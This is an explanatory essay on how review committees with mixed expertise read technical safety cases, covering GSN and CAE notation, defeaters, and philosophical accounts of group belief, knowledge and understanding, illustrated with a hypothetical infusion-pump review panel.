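# How review committees with mixed expertise understand technical safety reports

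## What is a committee asked to understand?

In a technical safety report, the developer or operator of a hazardous system explains why the system is safe enough to use. Engineers write such reports for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices, and developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write them too. The reports draw on many fields. One on a medical device may rest on electronics, software testing, pharmacology and the working habits of hospital staff, and few readers know all of these well. Regulators and companies therefore often give the report to a committee whose members come from different fields. Engineers and psychologists have gathered evidence on the practical question of whether a committee can understand a report that no single member understands. The question is also philosophical, because the answer depends on what understanding is and whether a group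 can have it.

### The safety case

In many industries the report takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They also quote a definition under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so a case that its readers cannot follow does not meet the definition even if the system is safe.

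Under the older approach, an operator claimed safety by complying with the regulator's rules. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, links the move away from this approach to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Safety standards existed in both cases, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought safety through. The burden of showing this then moved to them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, identifies the explicit argument as the new element of assurance cases, which include safety cases but also cover properties such as security. A traditional guideline essentially specifies only the evidence to produce. For example, DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs without giving an explicit rationale for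 them.

A safety case has three components. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". Evidence includes test results, analyses and service records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. Rushby stresses that the steps in the argument are rarely proofs. Each gives strong but incomplete support, so a reader has to check that every step is there and judge how strong it is.

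Kelly found that writers neglect the argument more often than any other component. He based this finding on his experience as a reviewer and discussions with other practitioners, not on a count. He describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace how component failures combine into an accident) but almost no explanation of how the trees relate to the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess. Kelly also lists the report's usual headings, from scope, system description and hazards through risk assessment and test results to conclusions, and notes that a document can have all of them without containing a safety case. Most of the evidence is in separate test reports and hazard logs, so a committee that reads only the report sees a summary of it.

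The readers of a safety report vary by industry. Kelly names regulators, independent assessors and certification authorities. A regulator may pass the report to an advisory committee, a company's board may have to approve it, and outside auditors may check it. AI developers have started writing these reports more recently. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their own safety policies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. They object that most of this work justifies a system only at release, on the ground that its developers could not find dangerous behaviour in it, whereas an aerospace engineer would have to defend decisions made from design to decommissioning. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a committee that reads an AI safety case of this kind will learn little about how the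 developers built the system.

### One fragment in two notations

In an invented example, a hospital infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its makers must address over-infusion, in which the drug flows too fast. Their top claim is that any over-infusion ends before the dose becomes harmful. They support it with two smaller claims, that the pump sounds an alarm as soon as the flow exceeds the set rate and that the over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm. A bench test supports the first and a ward trial supports the second. The argument covers general wards, day and night, and assumes the drug is at standard strength.

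The makers could stop at a paragraph like that one, but Kelly objects that nobody can be sure all the parties read free text the same way. Two graphical notations are meant to remedy this. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, now defines it in its Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The consultancy Adelard developed the other notation and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The pump fragment comes out as follows.

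| Content of the fragment | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Any over-infusion ends before the dose turns harmful | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| General wards, day and night | Context | Text inside the claim |
| The drug is at standard strength | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Side-warrant |
| Argue first over detection, then over response | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The pump sounds an alarm as soon as the flow exceeds the set rate | Goal | Subclaim |
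| The over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm | Goal | Subclaim |
| Bench test report; ward trial report | Solutions (circles) | Evidence (rectangles) |

Rushby reads a side-warrant as essentially an assumption under which the step holds. He considers CAE and GSN closely related notations. CAE users put more weight on the written justification of each step, and GSN users on the overall structure. Arrows run from a goal down to its support in GSN, but from the support up to the claim in CAE. A rectangle stands for a claim in GSN and for evidence in CAE. A committee member who has learned one notation can therefore misread the other. Experiments can test which notation readers with mixed expertise follow better.

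A writer who draws arrows connecting a goal to two subgoals is asserting that if both subgoals are true, so is the goal. The working group adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. In the pump fragment, the assertion depends on how long a patient can tolerate the excess flow, which is not given in any of the boxes. If the limit were one minute, both subgoals could be true and the top goal false.

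GSN has a justification element for such matters, but the writer may omit both it and the strategy. Adelard likewise calls the argument node in CAE optional when the intended audience understands the approach well, although Rushby takes CAE to be stricter. Rushby worries that different readers will silently fill such gaps with different reasoning. These omissions are riskiest with a committee of mixed expertise, since a step that every pharmacologist finds obvious may be new to an engineer.

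### Understanding in one person

Philosophers have no agreed theory of understanding. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) uses a minimal conception with three conditions, which Boyd considers necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Suppose a nurse wants to understand why the pump's alarm sounds when the tube to the patient kinks. The pump keeps pushing fluid against the blockage, the pressure in the tube rises, and a sensor triggers the alarm once the pressure passes a limit.

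Boyd's first condition is representation. The nurse must have some picture of the fact and of the reasons that support it. If she knows only that kinks set off alarms, she is missing the reasons. The second condition is that the picture be correct. If she believed that a small camera watches the tube, her picture would be complete and coherent, but she still wouldn't understand the alarm. The third condition, and the one philosophers argue about most, is grasping. She must see how the claim depends on its reasons well enough to reason with them. A nurse who has memorized the manual's sentence about pressure has a correct picture but may be unable to use it.

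Boyd takes a sharper account of grasping from the philosopher Hills, who ties it to what a person can do. On her view, someone who grasps why a thing is so has a kind of control over the explanation and can do some or all of the following.

1. Follow an explanation that someone else gives. The engineer tells the nurse about the kink, the pressure and the sensor, and she can keep up.
2. Give the explanation in her own words. She tells a trainee that the pump is "pushing against a closed door".
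3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. She hears that the pressure in the tube has passed the limit, and concludes that the alarm will sound.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. She hears that the pump is running very slowly, so that pressure builds up slowly behind a kink, and concludes that the alarm will come late.
5. Supply the reason, given the conclusion. She hears the alarm and infers that the pressure has passed the limit.
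6. Supply a similar reason, given a similar conclusion. A colleague complains that the alarm took a long time to notice a kink, and she suggests the low flow rate as the cause.

Someone with a good memory can recite the manual, but if the manual doesn't cover slow rates, only someone who sees how the alarm depends on the pressure can work out the answer for the slow pump. Boyd also mentions Khalifa, for whom grasping includes reliably telling good explanations from bad ones. That ability is close to a reviewer's job, which is to decide whether the reasons in the report are the real reasons why the pump is safe.

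Understanding also comes in degrees. A reviewer can understand the alarm without being able to design one, and the philosophers do not settle how much understanding a reviewer needs to approve a pump.

### The report, the system and agreement

The nurse in these examples has the pump in front of her, whereas a committee usually has a report. Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives a general account of understanding one thing through another. She calls theories, models and maps "epistemic mediators", and her central point about them is that people must understand the mediator before it can help them understand anything else. For example, Rome and Miami lie some 50 centimetres apart on a map with a scale of one millimetre to ten miles. A reader must be able to use the scale to learn from the map that the cities are about 5,000 miles apart. Without it, the reader learns only how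 far apart they are on the paper.

Safety cases fit Malfatti's description well, though she does not discuss them. The reader of a safety case has to know how the boxes relate to the pump and which parts simplify it. Malfatti does not consider simplification a defect in itself. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small, which they are not, but a person who knows this can still use it to learn accurate information about gases. Someone who takes the model literally will draw wrong conclusions, and so will a committee member who does not realise that a failure model treats two linked faults as independent.

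A committee therefore needs to comprehend the report and understand the system. Comprehending the report means being able to use it, by restating its argument, drawing inferences from it, and saying what would change if a premise failed. Understanding the system means correctly grasping how and why it is safe or unsafe. A person can do one without the other. Malfatti points out that people can understand astrology, or the abandoned phlogiston theory of burning. Similarly, a committee can have a full command of a faulty safety case and be wrong about the pump. A technician who has repaired the pump for years may understand it well without having opened the report.

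Malfatti would say the report is still worth reading because people who have mastered an adequate mediator can deal with the thing itself. They can predict what it will do and use explanations to help control it. A faulty report doesn't give readers this ability, and they may not notice, because restating a bad argument fluently takes the same skills as restating a good one. In the GSN standard, the working group asks that the argument be comprehensible to everyone with a stake in it, and leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate. That decision concerns the pump, so understanding the report is necessary for the committee's task but not sufficient.

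Understanding an argument is also separate from agreeing with it. In one of Malfatti's thought experiments, the science teachers at a school privately deny that humans are changing the climate. They master the scientific theory for a school event and can tell a student what difference it makes to cycle to school instead of driving, but they still don't believe the theory. An auditor can likewise state a developer's argument better than the developer does and still reject it.

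A board member can also vote for a report without understanding it, on a colleague's word. Such a vote records acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. Malfatti writes that people can accept a claim or stop accepting it at will as their purposes change, and she contrasts this with endorsement, which must be based on evidence. A unanimous vote to approve is therefore poor evidence that the members understood the report.

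### The pump panel

Three hypothetical reviewers, an engineer, a nurse and a pharmacologist, receive the pump's safety case. All three read the claim that an over-infusion ends within two minutes of the alarm and find it satisfactory.

The nurse knows that an alarm can take six minutes to answer at night, but she sees no problem because she thinks the pump stops when the alarm sounds. The engineer knows that the pump runs until someone answers, but he assumes this will happen within two minutes, as the report implies. The pharmacologist knows that the dose becomes harmful after five minutes of excess flow, and she sees a comfortable margin because she is comparing that with the report's two minutes.

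Together, the three facts mean that at night the pump can run at the wrong rate for six minutes, one minute longer than the patient can safely tolerate. The top claim is therefore false, but no panel member knows all three facts.

Knowing two of the three facts would not have been enough either. The nurse and the engineer could work out that an over-infusion may last six minutes, but neither knows that five minutes is too long. The engineer and the pharmacologist would compare a two-minute overrun with a five-minute limit and be reassured. The nurse and the pharmacologist would see that six minutes is more than five, but the nurse would then explain that the pump stops itself. This is a cross-field flaw, a fault in a report that shows only when someone combines facts known to different specialists. Each reviewer could approve the part in his or her own field in good faith.

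In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step that supports it. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) phrase defeaters as clauses that begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight, *unless* the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sorted published defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, faults in the evidence, and contextual defeaters such as human error and monitoring failures. The collection is small, with six safety arguments drawn from ten papers, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The pump's flaw fits at least two of them. Slow answers at night are a contextual defeater, and if the ward trial took place by day, there is also a gap in the evidence.

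Since 2021 the GSN standard has had symbols for such doubts. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross goes over whatever the challenge defeats. The working group warns reviewers to challenge the right part of the argument, because evidence can be sound while the inference from it fails. A daytime ward trial may have measured the two minutes correctly, but the step from that result to a claim about nights as well is weak, and a log of night alarms would defeat it. The log alone would leave the top claim unsupported, while showing that the claim is false requires the engineer's fact and the pharmacologist's limit.

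Engineers have also proposed rules for finding and resolving defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a documented search for defeaters an essential part of the safety case, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) then requires the team to gather evidence on each defeater and either refute it or sustain it. If they sustain it, they must change the argument or the system. The pump's makers, for example, might redesign the machine so that it does stop itself. The case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But these rules apply only once somebody has stated the defeater, and nobody on the panel can do that yet.

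A newer proposal, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on who that somebody is. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including the background and expertise of the people who contributed to it. They reason that later reviewers can then judge how credible the challenge is and how broad the search was. They have tried the cards on two case studies of their own and leave user studies to future work. For the pump, the card would have to name three people, and none of them could fill it in until they had compared notes.

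## Can a committee hold a view its members do not hold?

The pump panel's signed finding will begin with words such as "The panel considers", and a hospital that reads it has to work out whose opinion this is. People ascribe opinions to boards, juries and governments every day, but philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true. The disagreement matters in practice for a mixed committee, because if a panel's opinion is only the sum of its members' opinions, the panel has missed any cross-field flaw that no reviewer noticed. If its opinion can be more than that, the panel might know something that none of its reviewers knows.

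### Adding up the members' beliefs

On the summative view, which Anthony Quinton gave its standard form in 1975, a group holds a belief if and only if all or most of its members hold it. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022) quotes his example: to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. The view works best for groups that have no organisation. For example, the passengers on a train can believe that it is going to London although they have never agreed on anything (Broncano-Berrocal, *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*).

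Committees are harder to account for because their members' opinions often carry unequal weight. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group of ten whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one. Two experts believe a claim and eight non-experts reject it. The claim wins by ten points to eight, so the group holds an opinion that most of its members think false. Summativists have loosened Quinton's condition to cover such groups. Some count only "operative" members, Raimo Tuomela's term for those with the authority to settle the group's position, and others weight each opinion. Faria (2021), in *Group Belief*, requires only that at least one member hold the belief. In all of these versions, a committee cannot believe something that no member believes.

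### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks a committee can hold a view that none of its members hold, and her strongest example is compromise. Suppose a philosophy department has to name the best candidate for a post. No member thinks Jane is the most qualified, but everyone expects the administration to approve her, so they agree to let "Jane is the most qualified candidate" stand as the department's view. According to Gilbert, the department now believes it.

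Shokri (2025) argues in *Group Belief* that a group believes a claim if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They become committed when they openly express their readiness to let the claim be the group's belief and this becomes common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They are then accountable to one another. If the pharmacologist agreed to the panel's view that the pump is acceptable and then bluntly denied it, her colleagues could rebuke her, even if she had never believed it.

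Gilbert also denies that a group believes something whenever all its members do. The members may all believe it but hide it from each other for fear of mockery. Or the same people may sit on a food committee and a library committee, and all believe that the faculty drinks too much coffee. She says that only the food committee believes this, because the library committee has no opinion on coffee.

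Kallestrup argues that a summativist about knowledge could answer by counting only what members know in their capacity as members, and by requiring them to know that their colleagues know it too. He gives the example of an epidemiologist who learns from a newspaper what drives infections. She cannot use this on a government advisory panel until she has consulted the study behind the report. A safety panel with similar standards might set aside the nurse's memory of slow nights until someone produced the alarm log.

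### The discursive dilemma

A committee can also reach a view that most of its members reject, without anyone compromising. Suppose all three reviewers agree that the pump's safety case is sound if the hazard list is complete and every listed hazard is controlled, and unsound otherwise. They then vote as follows.

| | The hazard list is complete | Every listed hazard is controlled | The case is sound |
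|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Pharmacologist | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The panel rejects the case if it votes on the conclusion, but if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from those votes, it approves a case that two of its three members consider unsound.

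Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Their theorem covers any rule that turns the members' yes-or-no judgments into judgments of the group, where the claims include at least two independent premises, their conjunction ("both premises are true") and the negation of each. They ask the rule to meet these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of judgments that individually rational members might hold.
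- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap their judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete (for each claim, it accepts either the claim or its negation), they are consistent, and they include whatever follows from them.

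No rule meets all of these conditions, as the pump panel shows. Anonymity and systematicity together require that claims with the same number of supporters get the same result. Exactly two reviewers accept that the list is complete, two accept that the hazards are controlled, and two accept that the case is *not* sound, so the rule must accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Accepting none also leads to a contradiction, because the completeness condition then forces the rule to accept that the list is incomplete, that some hazard is uncontrolled, and that the case is sound.

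The proof extends to larger panels. Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, gives a panel of any larger odd size in which the three claims still have equal support. In a panel of even size, a premise and its negation tie if half the members accept the premise and half reject it.

A committee that wants consistent findings has to give up one of the conditions.

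| Way out | Result for the pump panel | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | The case is sound | Systematicity |
| Vote on the conclusion alone | The case is unsound, with no group view on why | Completeness, and systematicity too |
| Require unanimity | No view on either premise or on the conclusion | Completeness |
| Let the engineer decide | The case is sound | Anonymity |
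| Discuss until the views fall into a suitable pattern | Depends on who changes their mind | Universal domain |

For the last of these, List and Pettit describe one pattern of views that keeps majority views consistent. The members of an odd-sized group must be able to stand in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the majority views are consistent if that person's views are. The three reviewers cannot form such a line with their current views, but they could if the pharmacologist came to accept that the hazards are controlled.

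List and Pettit build their theory of group agents on this result. They regard an organised group as an agent in its own right if it forms judgments and goals, acts on them, and keeps them rational over time. A panel that has to justify its findings and apply them to the next pump cannot keep accepting both premises while denying the conclusion. Its judgments must therefore sometimes differ from those of most members. Their best example is a group that votes on the premises, because its conclusions rest on what its members believe about them.

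Pettigrew (2022) gives a more extreme example in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. A hundred testers watch a hundred safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each tester believes that the batch passed every test but one, and each doubts a different test. Nobody believes the batch is safe, yet for any given test, 99 of the 100 believe that the batch passed. Pettigrew judges that the group believes the batch is safe. This is plausible if the lone doubts are lapses of attention. It is much less plausible if each tester is the only specialist in the test they doubt, and a mixed panel is closer to that situation. For example, when the pump panel votes on the hazard list, two people who do not work on wards outvote the nurse. The theorem does not settle which procedure a committee should choose.

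### Social knowing

Alexander Bird bases group knowledge on the division of labour and does not require votes or agreements. In Kallestrup's summary of his conditions, a social knower is a structure that characteristically produces propositions, has mechanisms whose function is to ensure that they are true, and feeds them into social action.

Kallestrup adapts Bird's strongest example, in which a physicist and a mathematician want to prove a conjecture. The physicist shows that a certain claim is true, and the mathematician proves that if it is true, the conjecture follows. The last step of their paper is already written, and they have arranged for an assistant to publish the paper once both parts arrive. Neither scientist hears from the other, so neither knows at the time of publication that the conjecture has a proof. On this view, the team still knows that the conjecture is true. Safety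 cases often have the same structure, in which specialists each support one subclaim and the top claim follows from all the subclaims together.

Bird goes further with the story of Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a neglected field. Some years later, Dr N, the journal's editor and referees, and everyone else who read the paper have died or forgotten it. Bird holds that science still knows the result, because a researcher who needs it can find it in the indexes. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, object that Bird makes it too easy to belong to a knowing group. On his account, someone who delivers a research team's mail would seem to belong to the group that believes the physics, because they also contribute to the team's goal.

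### Lackey's objections and her own account

Jennifer Lackey criticises all of these positions in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). Her main argument concerns lies. A liar states something while believing it to be false. Suppose the board of the tobacco company Philip Morris jointly accepts that smoking is safe. On Gilbert's view, the company now believes this, so it is not lying when it tells its customers that smoking is safe. Dunn, in a review of the book, finds this argument convincing against Gilbert, because Gilbert's view makes belief too easy to choose.

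Lackey thinks the argument from lies also applies to groups that vote on premises, since they could change their voting rule until they got the belief they wanted. Dunn disagrees, because a charter may fix the rule and members may vote sincerely. Such a group cannot choose its belief, though it may still believe something that no member does. If Dunn is right, the argument refutes belief by agreement but not other non-summative views.

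Lackey has a parallel argument about evidence, which she summarises in The Philosophers' Magazine. In her example, everyone at Philip Morris knows the research that links smoking to lung cancer, but they refuse to accept it jointly as a reason for the company to act. If a group's evidence were only what its members jointly accept, the company might be left with a few small studies in which nobody fell ill, and be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. She calls this absurd, because groups cannot pick and choose their evidence. A safety panel that agreed to leave the alarm log out of its discussions would be in the same position as the company.

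She does not return to Quinton's view, because counting beliefs can also produce nonsense. In her example, 99 prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third have good reason to think it is Alan alone, another third Bart alone, and the rest Chris alone. All 99 justifiably believe that someone is planning an escape. But 66 justifiably believe that it is not Alan, 66 that it is not Bart, and 66 that it is not Chris. A majority count therefore commits the group to believing both that someone is planning an escape and that no one is.

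Her own account combines a head count with a check on the members' reasons. A group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, and the bases of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, gives her stricter conditions for *justified* group belief:

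1. A significant percentage of the operative members justifiably believe the claim, and the combined bases of their beliefs are coherent.
2. If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, nothing would emerge that left the claim insufficiently probable.

In the pump panel's original review, all three members believed that any over-infusion ends before it does harm. The nurse believed this because she thought the pump stops itself, but the engineer knew that it does not. Because their bases for the belief conflict, the panel arguably had no belief on the matter under Lackey's conditions, despite its unanimity. Even if it had one, the belief was unjustified, since full disclosure would have shown that the six-minute delay exceeded the five-minute limit. Counting the members who held the belief, as Quinton does, would not have revealed either problem.

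The demand for coherent reasons has critics. Dunn describes advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some mainly because of its economy and others because of its politics. Their reasons are compatible, but if the economy worsens, what happens to the group's belief is just as unclear as it would be if their reasons conflicted. He suspects that taking Lackey's worry seriously would leave very few group beliefs. Pettigrew imagines scientists who support a theory for opposed reasons, and finds it natural to say that their community believes the theory, given the research it funds and the textbooks it teaches from. Brown, in *Group belief for a reason*, argues that a group can believe something for a reason that is not the reason any of its members believe it, and that this view deals better with members who have different reasons. Even if the critics are right about the word "belief",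 a safety panel whose members approve a case for incompatible reasons has at least one member who is mistaken about the system.

Lackey makes two further points against group knowledge of Bird's kind. First, if an unopened letter on her desk contains a friend's confession to a crime, she is in a position to know about the crime but does not yet know. Likewise, she says, science is in a position to know what an article reports if no living scientist has read it, but does not yet know. Second, groups act only through their members, and she asks what could lead any member to act on knowledge that none of them has.

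### Knowing what no member knows

Kallestrup concedes the case of Dr N. If the library burned down, the supposed knowledge would disappear without any scientist changing, so he concludes that nobody had it. But he defends the case of the physicist and the mathematician. Together they could readily retrieve and endorse the conjecture, which he considers enough for the team to believe it. Each of them also acted on his or her own result by sending it to the assistant under a plan they had made together. These two acts, and the knowledge behind them, explain why the team published.

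Kallestrup also argues that a jury can know something its jurors do not. In his example, the admissible evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant is guilty. But all the jurors have heard from a usually reliable source, wrongly this time, that he was at home. The judge tells them to ignore this hearsay. Kallestrup says the jury knows the defendant is guilty, but the hearsay prevents each juror from knowing it. Lackey replies that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, which has no bearing on whether the hearsay is true. Kallestrup answers that a criminal court can know things only through its legal rules.

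Kallestrup's answer fits safety reviews badly. A panel whose rules excluded ward anecdotes could ignore the nurse's correct report and still claim to know that the pump was safe, if it happened to be safe for other reasons. His safeguard is that a group cannot adopt standards at will, because they have to fit its purpose and the society around it.

Kallestrup thinks that the states, reasoning and relations of a group's members always determine what the group knows. Hiller and Randall deny this in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (2022), on the grounds that devices can also be part of a group. They start from one of Lackey's cases, in which different police officers hold the pieces of information needed to find a missing child but never share them. They agree with her that the police do not know where the child is. In their own version, a computer combines the officers'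 reports, prints the location and sends it to someone outside the force. In *Pluralism About Group Knowledge* (2023), they argue that the police in this version do know where the child is, although no officer has seen the printout.

Hiller and Randall name two necessary conditions. The group's structure must serve to gather or collate information about the claim, and it must be functioning properly with respect to that claim. This answers both of Lackey's points about knowledge, since the printout guides what the police do even though no officer has its contents in mind. It also means that two groups whose members have identical thoughts can differ in what they know if only one group has a working computer.

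In Koscholke's counterexample to Lackey, the founder of a lemonade company protects its recipe with a password that has as many characters as she has employees. She tells the first employee what the first character is. She tells the second what the second character is if the first is a particular character, and so on for the remaining employees. No employee can work out the last character alone, so none of them believes anything about it, and Lackey's first condition fails. Yet it seems natural to say that the employees as a group know the password, and therefore have a justified belief about its last character.

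Lackey could reply that they are only in a position to know it, as with the unopened letter. Koscholke answers that people know many things they have never brought to mind. For example, someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or some other arbitrary claim is true. He does not consider his arguments conclusive.

Together, the three facts held by the pump panel also imply that the top claim is false, but Koscholke's test suggests that the panel did not know this. He imagines passing questions into a closed room, where the employees would return much the same answers as one person who knew the password. The three reviewers would have answered yes if asked whether the pump was safe. Unlike the employees, who know that they hold parts of a password, the reviewers did not know that they had anything to combine. The panel would not meet Hiller and Randall's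 conditions either, unless its procedures included a way to collate what its members knew. Even under the accounts that most readily attribute knowledge to groups, a committee gets no credit for facts that it has no working way to combine.

### Do committees believe or only accept?

Several philosophers, among them K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli, deny that groups have beliefs. The agreements Gilbert describes are voluntary. Because acceptance is voluntary and belief normally is not, Wray concludes that when people ascribe a belief to a group, the group has only accepted a view. According to Simion and colleagues, Hakli adds that beliefs typically form automatically, as when a person sees a page and believes it is there, whereas a jury has to agree on its view. On his account, a group accepts a claim only if its members, or the operative ones, agree to take it together as the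 group's view.

Gilbert replies that the members choose to enter the commitment, but the group holds the belief, and it does not follow that the group chose it. She also argues that a theory of belief should respect how people use the word, and they routinely apply it to groups. Simion and colleagues disagree with Hakli, arguing that individuals form many beliefs by careful deliberation. They add that groups can know things their members have never agreed on. For example, a crew can know their ship's speed even though each sailor attends to a separate task and none has considered the question. Gilbert and a co-author wrote in 2014 that the debate had reached "something of a stalemate".

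The choice between the two sides makes little difference to someone reading a committee's signed finding. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a dress-code committee whose king arrives naked. A fearsome guard asks whether the king's clothes are suitable for dinner, and everyone nods. A committee that sincerely approved of the clothes would have left the same record. Gilbert would call the result a belief and Wray would call it an acceptance, but both can agree that the members have let a claim stand as the committee's position. Lackey can agree too because, as Dunn explains, she allows groups to assert things that no member asserts, on the grounds that people can authorise someone to speak for them but not to believe for them. The pump panel's signatures would therefore establish its official position and make the members answerable for it. They are good evidence that the members believe the finding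 only if the members had no other reason to sign, such as a deadline or deference to a colleague.

Other recent authors hold that "the committee believes" has several legitimate meanings. Broncano-Berrocal distinguishes three. A *dominant* group belief is held by a significant percentage of all members, an *operative* belief by a significant percentage of the operative members, and an *authorized* belief by enough members with the weight to settle the group's position. Suppose most of a regulator's staff think a pump is unsafe, and so do eight of the ten people on its review committee, who are its operative members. The other two are experts whose opinions settle the regulator's position, and they think the pump is safe. The regulator's dominant and operative belief is then that the pump is unsafe, while its authorized belief is that the pump is safe. All three kinds of belief require some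 members to hold the belief themselves.

To cover compromise in the same account, Shokri proposes that a group believes a claim when a sufficient majority of its members believe it *given the group's considerations* and are mutually aware of this. Each member of Gilbert's department could think that Jane is not the best candidate, but that she is the best one given the department's situation. Safety findings often have this conditional form, since a panel typically approves a system on the evidence supplied and for a stated use. The proposal's weakness is that Shokri's definition of group considerations includes power relations and mutual expectations as well as evidence, so a reader of the finding would have to ask which of these persuaded the members.

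Pettigrew recommends that people stop ascribing beliefs to groups. Listeners often cannot tell which meaning a speaker intends, and may draw false conclusions even from a true and sincere statement. The pump panel could follow his advice by reporting that two reviewers consider the hazard list complete, two consider every listed hazard controlled, and only the engineer considers the case sound.

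## Can a committee understand what no member understands?

Suppose an engineer, a nurse and a pharmacologist review the safety of a hospital's drug pump. If their panel reports only how each of them voted, the hospital learns what they think but not why. A year later, it may want to know what would happen if the pharmacy switched to a stronger drug. Answering that requires understanding why the pump is safe or unsafe, and the three reviewers may need to work together to answer it. Philosophers disagree about whether the panel would then understand something that none of its members does.

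### Different reasons for the same conclusion

On the summative view, a group understands why something is so if and only if all or most of its members do. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd gives a counterexample in which two historians disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames invading tribes, and Tamika blames corrupt government. In the example, either cause alone would have been enough, so each historian has found a real cause and understands the fall to some degree. But the pair can't give a consistent explanation or agree on what lessons to draw, and a student who consulted them together would leave confused. Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand why Rome fell, although both members do.

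Safety reviewers can agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason for it. Suppose a pump has a valve that shuts off excess flow, and delivers only a drug that is harmless at many times the normal dose. The engineer thinks the valve makes the pump safe, the pharmacologist thinks the drug does, and each believes the other has missed the main reason. Both approve the pump, and both are partly right. But if the hospital asks whether it may use the pump for a more dangerous drug, the engineer will say yes and the pharmacologist will say no.

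A defender of the summative view could require that most members understand for the same reasons. Boyd considers counting members' reasons as well as their conclusions, but this brings back the discursive dilemma, because most members may accept each of two causes while only a minority accepts the explanation that combines them. Boyd allows that someone may solve this problem. His example of the historians is also weak in one respect, because two colleagues who happen to share a subject are hardly an organised group.

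### Distributed grasping

On the non-summative view, whether a group understands something does not depend on how many of its members do, but defenders of this view have to explain how a group could grasp anything. Seeing how a claim depends on its reasons seems to happen within one person's mind. If the engineer has one reason and the pharmacologist has another, it isn't clear who sees the connection. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping.

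His answer starts from physical grasping. A man falls into a fast river and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for the friend, so three other people take hold. None of them could keep a grip alone, but as a group they grasp the rope firmly enough to pull the man ashore and steer him around obstacles.

By analogy, Boyd proposes that a group grasps a claim and its relation to its reasons if and only if it meets two conditions:

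1. The group represents the claim and the reasons for it. Boyd leaves open how a group does this and asks only that the material be somewhere within the group.
2. The members rely on one another. They recognise that they are contributing to the shared goal of understanding the claim, and that they could not reach it on their own.

The reliance has to be mutual. If the first friend were a bodybuilder who could manage the rescue alone, and the others only touched the rope to look helpful, he would understand the rescue but the group would not. Likewise, if the engineer wrote the panel's entire analysis and his colleagues merely signed it, only the engineer would understand it. Boyd relaxes the condition for large organisations such as big laboratories, where people may rely only on their own team as long as the teams rely on one another.

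### The two repair shops

Boyd illustrates the definition with two car repair shops whose specialists are equally skilled. At Dependable Autobody, each car passes between specialists in a fixed order, and they trust each other to do their part. The specialists at Dysfunctional Autobody don't get along, so they look at cars in no particular order and constantly recheck each other's work because they distrust it. Cars tend to leave both shops in working order, but Dysfunctional takes much longer.

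Boyd then imagines a car that makes an odd noise because of a combination of brake and alignment problems. Either shop would get rid of the noise, but only Dependable could tell the owner what had caused it and what similar trouble to expect. He concludes that Dependable understands how to fix cars and that Dysfunctional lacks much of this understanding.

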